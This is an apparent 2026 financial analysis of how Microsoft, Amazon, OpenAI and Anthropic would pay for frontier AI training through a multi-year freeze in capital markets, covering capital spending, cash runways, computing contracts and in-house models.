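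Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects capital expenditure of about $170 billion for calendar 2026, including more than $50 billion in the last quarter (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The company had earlier forecast $190 billion (The Star, 2026, *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex*) and then $175 billion (财联社, 2026, *微软，业绩全面超预期*). Thrift doesn't seem to explain the whole reduction, since Hood said that late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers had held down spending in the September quarter and that demand still exceeded supply.

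About 75% of that quarter's spending went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社. A company can stop ordering chips more easily than it can abandon a half-finished building, so this shift makes Microsoft's spending easier to cut. But Microsoft had also signed data-centre leases worth $329.1 billion that hadn't yet begun. If those ran for 15 years on average, they would add about $22 billion a year to its bills.

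Amazon already spends more cash than its operations bring in. They generated $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, but free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, on robots and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Spending reached $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone and will be significantly higher in 2027, according to an account of Amazon's analyst call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

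The table repeats the calculation made for Alphabet and Meta, in billions of dollars, and again ignores savings, dividends and debt repayments.

| | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September quarter | 58 | 45 | none |
| Microsoft, December quarter as planned | 58 | 52 | none |
| Microsoft, the same, if Azure revenue falls 30% | 48 | 52 | 7% |
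| Amazon, twelve months to September | 168 | 211 | 20% |
| Amazon, 2026 plan | 168 | 220 | 24% |
| Amazon, a year at the third-quarter pace | 168 | 304 | 45% |
| Amazon, the same, if operating cash flow grows 29% again | 217 | 304 | 28% |
| Amazon, 2026 plan, if AWS revenue falls 30% | 113 | 220 | 49% |

Azure is Microsoft's cloud business and AWS is Amazon's. Both sell much besides AI, so a 30% fall in their whole revenue is a harsh version of the third freeze. Microsoft's rows assume that cash flow in later quarters will match September's, which is uncertain because business customers' payments bunch at certain times of year. Hood said only that free cash flow would stay positive in the fiscal year to June 2027.

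Amazon's twelve-month cash flows come from its own results release. The other figures come from the press, which took Microsoft's cash flows and Amazon's third-quarter spending from the companies' results, the plans for 2026 from what executives told analysts, and the lease total from a Microsoft securities filing.

### Microsoft's models

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs the Microsoft AI division. In June 2026 it released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. Microsoft said that people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests, and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). The division released seven more models on 17 November. The main one for programmers, MAI Code 2, reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price, according to Microsoft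 AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). That comparison may overstate the model's ability, since Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, describes a steep drop in performance on another coding test, SWE-Atlas.

MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced in October, is a better guide to the company's ambitions. It is a base model, which means it has been trained to predict text but has not had the further training that would make it a useful assistant. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and uses 80 billion of them at a time. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report, Suleyman told staff that the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing to train. The comparison relied on confidential information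 that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models.

In November Suleyman gave a figure that outsiders can compare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories all publish their models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

log-perplexity = −(sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each correct next token) ÷ number of tokens

*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, where lower is better. GPT-4, from 2023, scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Microsoft's model therefore trailed them by at least a sixth of the improvement OpenAI had made since GPT-4. Suleyman now described his model as "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than he had made to staff.

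So Microsoft can train a base model roughly one generation behind OpenAI's best. Its training beyond the base model is harder to judge. In mid-November, the reasoning model in its public catalogue was still MAI-Thinking-1, from June.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon's Frontier Model Research team released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Anyone can download its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) includes unusually full comparisons, many of which Ergo loses. The table compares some of Ergo's scores, out of 100, with those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

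| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private tasks, very long | 20.5 | 13.1 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public coding test) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| FrontierML (public machine-learning test) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 42.9 | 57.5 |

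Ergo scores slightly higher than both closed models on DeepSWE. On Amazon's private coding tasks, it solves 65%, compared with 85% for Opus 5.5, and it solves about a third as many very long tasks as Opus does. The private results are probably more informative, because Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data, while public questions tend to leak into every developer's. An outside ranking of models on agent tasks put Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

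Ergo did beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's previous-generation models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the private coding tasks. Amazon advertises it mainly for its speed and its cost of $1.41 a task, and Microsoft markets its November models similarly. A cloud company can save a lot of money by replacing a partner's expensive model with its own, even if its own is only adequate.

### Could they take over the frontier?

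If OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer afford to train, it would free up computing capacity it rents from Microsoft, Amazon and others, and its researchers would look for new jobs. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's technology. On this argument, frontier training would move to the owners of the data centres, and either developer's failure would change who trained the best models without greatly slowing the work.

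Microsoft and Amazon would both have the money to keep funding frontier training runs through an investment drought. OpenAI's commitment of around $50 billion for compute in 2026, which covers both research and inference, is a generous allowance for a frontier research programme. It equals 29% of Microsoft's capital expenditure plan and 23% of Amazon's. Training cover for a programme of that size would be about 4.6 at Microsoft, based on four times the September quarter's cash flow, and 3.4 at Amazon. If cloud revenue fell 30%, cover would still be 3.8 at Microsoft and 2.3 at Amazon. Neither company discloses what it spends on research compute.

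Staff could move quickly too. Suleyman brought most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, to Microsoft in 2024. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the company's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might accept. But they were using the offer to get Altman back, and they stayed once he returned. In a real collapse, Google, Meta and any surviving specialist would bid for the same people, and a team split among several employers would be worth much less than one that moved together.

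The argument is weaker on model quality. Microsoft and Amazon have both shown that they can follow closely, but following is probably cheaper than leading, and Microsoft had private information about the models it was trying to match. Its quarter-of-the-compute result may reflect real efficiency, but it doesn't show what Microsoft would have to spend if nobody were ahead of it. A follower that became the leader would have to pay for many more failed experiments. It would have some time, though, because being a generation behind would matter less each month if the specialists stopped training.

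### What Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology

Unlike Amazon, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025. Its rights cover the models' weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning them. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel's decision, its models had to stay under a computing limit. The companies described that limit as well above the systems of the time, but at the industry's rate of growth, it could soon constrain Microsoft's models.

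Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their deal in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud. Amazon now offers GPT-6 Astra to its own customers. The full contract is not public, so it is unclear which of the October restrictions still apply.

If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could probably keep running and adapting OpenAI's latest models. American bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep using technology as it stood when the owner filed for bankruptcy, though nobody would then have to improve it. Those models would give Microsoft a much better starting point than its own MAI-Base-2 and perhaps save it a year. Amazon owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its shares don't entitle it to either company's model weights.

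### Selling computing instead

The strongest reason to doubt a takeover is that Microsoft and Amazon can do well without one. In the third quarter, AWS earned $17.8 billion of operating profit on $46 billion of revenue, a 39% margin, and provided almost two thirds of Amazon's operating profit. When customers want every chip, a cloud company that uses chips for its own research gives up all the rent on them and saves almost nothing, because it has already paid for the machines. A $50 billion research programme would then cost nearly $50 billion a year in lost sales.

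If demand fell, some chips would sit idle, and using them for research would cost little beyond electricity and staff. Microsoft and Amazon could therefore train models most cheaply in whichever of the three freezes hurt cloud profits most. But their shareholders would also be most anxious to see costs fall then, and unlike Meta, neither company has a founder with enough votes to ignore them.

The companies have said different things about which course they prefer. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most businesses using several. Amazon already sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Chinese developers, so it would then profit whichever one a customer chose. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued for more independence. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes his explanation in October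 2025 of why Microsoft was turning away some large computing customers: "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability". A year later Microsoft was still struggling to balance its partners' needs against those of its own models, according to Herrera. The partners' business is hard to turn down, since Anthropic alone has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033.

Microsoft is therefore a plausible successor if OpenAI fails, because it has the money, a capable team and a licence to OpenAI's technology to build on. Amazon could also afford to take over from a failed developer, but it has shown less interest in doing so. If Anthropic survived, Amazon would probably rent chips to it before trying to replace it.

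### The three freezes

An equity freeze would hardly affect Microsoft, because it has no need to sell shares. In late October it priced $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Amazon would have to borrow. At the 2026 rate of spending it would be short by $52 billion a year, or $103 billion over the 24 months. That total is slightly less than one year of its operating profit at the third-quarter rate. Lenders should be willing to lend that much, though the higher spending planned for 2027 would require larger loans.

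In a full freeze, Microsoft could pay for its December-quarter plan with about $6 billion to spare. That is less than the $10.2 billion it returned to shareholders in the September quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, so it would probably stop buying back shares. Its bigger problem would be the data centres it has agreed to lease, because some of their builders would not be able to borrow the money to finish them. Amazon would have to cut spending by 24% from its 2026 level, to $168 billion, still nearly a third more than it spent in 2025. Ergo's team could be safe within that budget, but Amazon's cloud customers would compete with it for every new chip.

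If AI demand fell as well, Microsoft would need to cut its building plans by about 7%, and Amazon might have to halve its own. Even then, Amazon would have about $113 billion a year for equipment, enough to support a frontier research programme. Both companies would also lose rent from AI developers that could no longer pay. Microsoft's cloud order book, part of it owed by OpenAI, would be worth less than its stated $677 billion, but Microsoft could use the computing capacity freed by broken contracts for its own models.

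## OpenAI: large losses and a funding round that is hard to fill

OpenAI has no older business to pay for its models. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions, access to its models and, since February 2026, advertising. It expects to take in about $35 billion in 2026 and spend about $80 billion. At the start of December it had roughly $100 billion. That would last almost two years if revenue triples in 2027 as planned, and about a year and a half if revenue stays at its autumn level. Halving planned research compute would add seven months to a year.

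### Cash in the bank and cash going out

OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders depend on what investors and insiders tell reporters. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), relaying reporting by the technology news site The Information, says it held more than $100 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a person familiar with its finances told Fortune it had $130 billion "on its balance sheet", which could include investments as well as cash. The calculations below start from $100 billion, which is roughly the September figure plus the $11 billion OpenAI had raised by early November, minus two months of cash use.

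Banks are unlikely to add much. OpenAI announced a $4 billion credit line in October 2024, which would cover less than a month at the current pace. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

In February OpenAI expected to use $25 billion of cash in 2026, up from $8 billion in 2025, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). By the start of December it forecast $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The last row of this table adds revenue to cash used to give a rough figure for total spending.

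| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026, as first forecast | 2026, latest forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13 | 30 | 35 | 105 |
| Cash used | 8 | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Implied spending | 21 | 55 | 80 | 145 |

Revenue for 2026 is about $5 billion above the first forecast, but spending is $25 billion above it. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three, or almost $14 billion a quarter. That is $55 billion a year, and the rate in December was probably higher because spending sped up in the second half. The $40 billion forecast for 2027 therefore assumes that OpenAI will use cash more slowly than it does now while its spending rises by 80%, which is possible only if revenue triples.

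OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was $13.5 billion. About $2.6 billion of that was stock compensation, which uses no cash, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Without it, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, compared with $10.1 billion on $6.7 billion the quarter before. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, even though the total loss grew.

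If the fourth quarter's loss matches the third's, OpenAI's adjusted losses from April to December will total about $32 billion. OpenAI expects to use $41 billion of cash over the same months. The other $9 billion or so is probably going to equipment, deposits and other things that accountants don't yet count as running costs. OpenAI is developing its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and a consumer device.

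OpenAI's training cover is below zero. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference. If it split the roughly $50 billion it committed to compute in 2026 the same way, research compute cost about $25 billion. Without research compute, OpenAI would still have used $20 billion of cash, so its cover is −20 ÷ 25, or −0.8. If $10 billion of that cash went on long-lived equipment, which operating cash flow leaves out, cover improves to −0.4. On either figure, revenue did not cover inference, staff and other running costs, so investors paid for all of the training.

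### The September correction

In September OpenAI indicated to investors that its annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion, but on 8 October it emerged that the company had since given investors a figure of about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

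The $20 billion gap implies that OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share of sales than Anthropic's do. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 cents of every dollar it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. At that rate, the gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than OpenAI sells in total. If OpenAI's partners kept four fifths, for instance, $25 billion of sales through them would account for the gap. In a drought, the lower revenue figure is the relevant one, because OpenAI can't pay for training with money its cloud partners have kept.

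The $50 billion figure amounts to $12.5 billion a quarter, which is consistent with the nearly $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for the last quarter of 2026. The figure is still partly a projection, because OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

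Annualised revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, some 20% below what OpenAI had expected by then. The company had hoped to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Insiders partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only on 17 November, so it can explain at most the last two weeks of the two months without growth. Competition probably explains more. GPT-6 Astra sold well in September, largely because it matched Anthropic's best model at 40% of the cost per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which was nearly as good as Anthropic's best model and also cost 40% as much. In October Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

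虎嗅网 also gives figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of estimated spending there in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its launch. OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, so these figures overstate the wider shift in spending, but they show how quickly OpenAI could lose part of its revenue if its models fell behind.

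### The autumn round

OpenAI had planned to raise its next large sum by listing on the stock market, and filed confidentially to do so in June. In August it told staff that the listing would wait until 2027 at the earliest. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, warned them that Anthropic might list first (Tangermann, 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*). In September Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave concerns about AI safety as the reason for not listing in 2026. OpenAI turned to private investors for funding until it could list.

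OpenAI opened talks in late September to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion before the new money (The Straits Times, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, 2026). The revenue correction came out about a week later. By 25 October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the fund manager Coatue leading the round (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). People involved called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to the listing, which suggested that OpenAI didn't urgently need the money. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion and had to extend the deadline. In early December it was still trying to fill the round, and the target was down to $20 billion. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

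This was a mild test of a drought, because investors had plenty of money in November, when they put more than $100 billion into Anthropic. They objected to OpenAI's price. At $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys only 1.6% of the company, and OpenAI could probably have filled the round by accepting a lower valuation. In an equity freeze, investors would not buy at any price. The round is also small relative to OpenAI's needs. At the average pace since April, $11 billion covers about ten weeks, and the full $20 billion would cover a little over four months.

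Even so, OpenAI, which had been used to turning investors away, found buyers for just over a third of what it first wanted to sell. Landymore recounts that investors told the Financial Times they were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was using cash. An adviser to wealthy investors said that none of their clients wanted to take part. When money was plentiful, OpenAI had been able to raise it despite this secrecy. When Brad Gerstner, one of its investors, asked Altman about revenue, Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares (Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*).

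Anthropic's listing made OpenAI's valuation harder to justify because investors could now compare Anthropic's audited accounts with leaked figures from OpenAI. In the third quarter, Anthropic had 70% more revenue than OpenAI and an operating loss of $567 million. An investor in both companies told the newspaper, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." Two other investors thought OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless investor sentiment improved soon. Some of the difficulty came from a general fall in AI shares that month.

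OpenAI replied that its advertising was growing fast, that it saw new business in cybersecurity, and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Advertising is growing fast, but the sums are small. Annualised advertising revenue was $1 billion in August (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Friar put it at $3 billion on 3 December, a figure she based on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year. Even at face value, $3 billion is 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. OpenAI gave no figure for its Daybreak cybersecurity products.

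Business sales are the strongest part of the reply. They now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and companies can increase their spending on AI much more than households can. But the doubling happened before October, and total revenue has been flat since, so either business sales have nearly stopped growing or other revenue has been shrinking.

OpenAI has also begun to act as if it expects money to be scarce. In early December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that until the listing they should favour work that brings in revenue soon and stop treating user numbers as the main measure of success. The same week, OpenAI dropped its plan to stop supplying models to Grok Build, a coding tool owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

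### The $750 billion of computing

OpenAI's $750 billion figure for compute to 2030 is a forecast of spending, though press reports often describe it as commitments. The figure has changed a lot. In November 2025 Altman cited about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, and in July it raised that to $750 billion (Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation from the same month gave a combined figure of $856 billion for computing and infrastructure (Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Some of these differences come from what each figure includes.

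Three contracts make up much of the total. The amounts for Amazon and Microsoft come from 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, and Oracle's comes from 虎嗅网. When OpenAI signed the Oracle contract, it was reported to run for about five years, starting in 2027. The last column divides each contract's amount evenly across its years.

| Supplier | Reported total, billions of dollars | Period | Due by the end of 2030 if spread evenly |
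|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 300 | about five years from 2027 | 240 |
| Microsoft | 250 | not disclosed | unknown, at most 250 |
| Amazon | 138 | eight years | about 86 |

On these assumptions, the three suppliers would receive at most $576 billion by the end of 2030. At least $174 billion of the forecast must therefore be for smaller suppliers, OpenAI's own sites, or capacity that it hasn't ordered yet. OpenAI could abandon the unordered capacity at no cost. However, according to 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026), it has committed $20 billion to a data centre in Georgia as part of a renewed effort to control its own sites. If it had leased the site instead, the landlord would have had to raise that money.

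The contracts are not public, so it is hard to establish how much of the rest is binding. Oracle reports $638 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet earned, and accounting rules allow only enforceable contracts in that total, so OpenAI's promise to Oracle is probably binding in some form. But a customer normally starts paying for a data centre when it can use it, and most of OpenAI's six gigawatts from Oracle is still in development. Nobody outside the companies knows whether OpenAI must pay for a finished site it no longer wants, what it would owe for leaving early, or whether it can delay. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft has no published schedule, and the two companies rewrote other parts of their agreement in April 2026.

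The annual payments are still worryingly large. Oracle's contract averages $60 billion a year and Amazon's $17 billion, which together come to one and a half times OpenAI's annualised revenue. OpenAI also has to pay Microsoft, its staff and others. Axios reported that by April Friar had privately questioned whether OpenAI could fund future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster.

Suppliers have already changed some plans. Nvidia signed a letter of intent in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and early in 2026 the two companies replaced it with a $30 billion share purchase (Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026)). This is weak evidence that Oracle would be as flexible, because a letter of intent is much easier to abandon than a signed lease.

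A full freeze would also reduce OpenAI's bill by limiting how many data centres Oracle could finish. Oracle has been spending far more than it earns, and planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders to continue. If it couldn't raise the money, OpenAI wouldn't have to pay for the data centres Oracle failed to finish. OpenAI's cash would last longer, but it would have less computing power for training.

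### How long the money would last

The calculation needs a figure for 2028, and the July presentation provides a rough one. It forecast that OpenAI would use $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027 gives

278 − 45 − 40 = 193

which is about $64 billion a year for the last three years. The heaviest need for outside money therefore comes after 2027. (Stan argues that the cash forecast could fall while the computing forecast rose because partners finance much of the building. That may be so, but the figures can be reconciled without it. OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue over the five years, and adding $278 billion gives $1,118 billion of spending. That would cover $856 billion of computing and leave about $52 billion a year for everything else.)

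Research compute also has to be estimated. Compute was about five eighths of OpenAI's spending in 2026. The same share of the $145 billion planned for 2027 would be about $91 billion. If half of that goes to research, research compute would come to about $45 billion, and halving it would save about $23 billion a year.

If revenue falls short of the plan, OpenAI would need less computing to serve customers. The table assumes that every missing dollar of revenue saves 50 cents of cost. With revenue level at $50 billion, for example, OpenAI is $55 billion below its 2027 plan and saves $27.5 billion, so

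shortfall = 40 + 55 − 27.5 = 67.5

and $100 billion lasts 100 ÷ 67.5 years, or 18 months. In the rows where revenue misses the plan, the second year repeats the first. Money is in billions of dollars.

| | Revenue in 2027 | Shortfall a year, spending as planned | Runway in months | Shortfall a year, research compute halved | Runway in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity freeze, revenue on plan, $20 billion of new loans | 105 | 40, then 64 | 27 | 17, then 41 | 42 |
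| Full freeze, revenue on plan | 105 | 40, then 64 | 23 | 17, then 41 | 36 |
| Full freeze, revenue level | 50 | 68 | 18 | 45 | 27 |
| Full freeze with falling demand | 35 | 75 | 16 | 52 | 23 |

If revenue triples, OpenAI comes within about $4 billion of surviving a full freeze without changing anything. The Financial Times similarly reported in September that the company was on track to use up its March funding by 2028. In an equity freeze, a small loan would close the gap. The $20 billion of borrowing in the first row is a guess, because an unrated company with these losses is not a strong borrower. If OpenAI couldn't borrow at all, an equity freeze would be as hard on it as a full freeze, except that its landlords could still borrow to build.

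The third row deserves more weight than the second because revenue had been flat for two months by December and OpenAI has already raised its 2026 forecast by 80%. An overrun of that size in 2027 would turn $40 billion into $72 billion and leave a runway of 17 months, even if first-year revenue met the plan. If OpenAI really has $130 billion, it would last 29 months on plan, 23 with level revenue and 21 with falling demand.

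OpenAI's runway depends as much on its computing contracts as on its starting cash. If it had to pay for all the computing it planned regardless of demand, its costs would not fall when revenue did. Its cash would then last 13 months with flat revenue and 11 months with falling demand. Halving research would not help much unless the contracts also allowed OpenAI to return the chips.

Halving the 2027 research plan would leave about $23 billion, close to what OpenAI probably spent on research compute in 2026. OpenAI would be giving up growth, and because its computing has tripled each year, it would fall well behind its roadmap. It could still easily afford its final training runs.

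A limit on computing would slow OpenAI's researchers as well as shrink its training runs, because researchers now use AI agents to help run experiments. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, 62% more than in September, according to figures that 虎嗅网 took from a company report. At that rate, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000, though the agents cost OpenAI less than the public price.

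### Would it fail or shrink?

OpenAI might fail in a drought first because of its contracts. It could dismiss staff and cancel experiments within weeks, but it may have promised Oracle $60 billion a year, which would be harder to cut. Its training cover is below zero, so it would lose money even if it stopped all research. The $2.6 billion a quarter that it pays in shares would also do less to keep staff if they didn't know when they could sell.

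虎嗅网 describes a circle in which slower growth makes it harder to raise money, less money buys less computing, and less computing leads to weaker models and slower growth. OpenAI's revenue in the autumn gives this argument some support. It rose by almost half in the quarter when OpenAI had a strong new model at a good price, and stopped growing as soon as rivals matched it. Cutting research might therefore reduce revenue that the table assumes OpenAI would keep.

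This argument is strongest for business customers and software developers. Axios found that several large companies were avoiding long contracts with any one AI developer so that they could change supplier. The argument applies less to ChatGPT's paying users, who passed 100 million on 2 December. Consumer sales make up less than half of OpenAI's $50 billion, so each of these users brings in at most about $250 a year. They can cancel in any month, but most don't follow benchmark results, and a great many would have to cancel before OpenAI lost as much revenue as it could lose from a few hundred large customers.

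If OpenAI kept $20 billion a year from consumers and lost half of its business sales, it would still have over $30 billion a year in revenue, nearly as much as in all of 2026, and $100 billion in the bank to pay for the transition. It could drop the consumer device, slow work on its own chip, serve free users with smaller models and show them more advertisements. Each of these steps would hurt its growth plans, but none would stop it from training models.

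OpenAI's suppliers would have good reasons to help. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI and would struggle to find another tenant for so much capacity during a freeze, so it would probably accept lower or later payments before forcing its largest customer into bankruptcy. If talks failed, the business might still survive bankruptcy. American law lets a company reorganising under court protection reject leases and contracts it can't afford, leaving the suppliers to claim part of their losses as creditors. OpenAI's shareholders could lose everything while ChatGPT kept running and a smaller research team kept training models.

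Shrinking is therefore the more likely outcome, provided that OpenAI acts early. If demand fell during a freeze and OpenAI cut research in the first month, its money would last about 23 months, and modest concessions from suppliers would get it through the rest of the freeze. If it kept to its plan for a year in the hope that investors would return, it would have $25 billion left, enough for about six months even if it then halved research. Such a delay is a worry because Altman has usually responded to doubts about money by planning to buy more computing.

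OpenAI could avoid most of this by accepting a lower share price while investors are still buying. Selling a tenth of the company at the March valuation of $852 billion would raise $85 billion, as much cash as OpenAI expects to use in 2026 and 2027 combined.

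## Anthropic: large cash reserves and larger computing contracts

In November 2026 Anthropic sold a large block of shares while investors still wanted them, a step OpenAI has put off. It entered December with roughly $250 billion in cash reserves, and in the first half of the year revenue from customers had more than covered its training costs, so two years of closed capital markets would do it little harm. A fall in demand would hurt it more, because it has signed $900.9 billion of contracts, mostly for computing, and most of the customers it relies on to pay for them can leave at short notice.

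### The first half of 2026

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October gave outsiders their first full look at its accounts. The cash-flow figures below come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the computing costs from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and the losses from *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and its follow-up.

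| January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Research compute and infrastructure | 9.7 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |
| Net loss | 80.7 |
| Operating cash flow | 3.93 |
| Capital expenditure | 0.48 |
| Free cash flow | 3.45 |

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper while its bank balance grew. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from changes in the value of what it owed, chiefly *convertible notes*, loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion in return for shares worth $1 billion, and the company's value then triples before the shares change hands. The company now owes shares worth $3 billion, and accounting rules make it record a $2 billion loss, though it pays no cash. When the notes convert, the company issues new shares, which leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of it. The blogger Zvi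 Mowshowitz, who went through the whole prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), considered the notes effectively converted already.

Training cover for the half-year is

(3.93 + 9.7) ÷ 9.7 = 1.4

so the business paid for its research compute and had some cash left over. OpenAI's cover is below zero.

This ratio is imperfect because it compares cash with expenses. The $3.93 billion is the cash Anthropic received in the half-year minus the cash it paid out. The $9.7 billion is the computing expense it recorded, whether or not it had paid the bills yet. Cash flow improves when a customer pays before Anthropic has done the work, or when a supplier's June invoice isn't due until August. Both effects are large at a company that more than doubles its sales in a quarter, and they shrink when growth slows.

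Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes stock compensation and some other non-cash costs, was $1.62 billion for the half-year. Operating cash flow was $2.3 billion higher, probably because of payment timing and interest on Anthropic's savings. Using adjusted operating income instead of cash flow lowers cover to 1.2, which gives a rough idea of how much timing matters.

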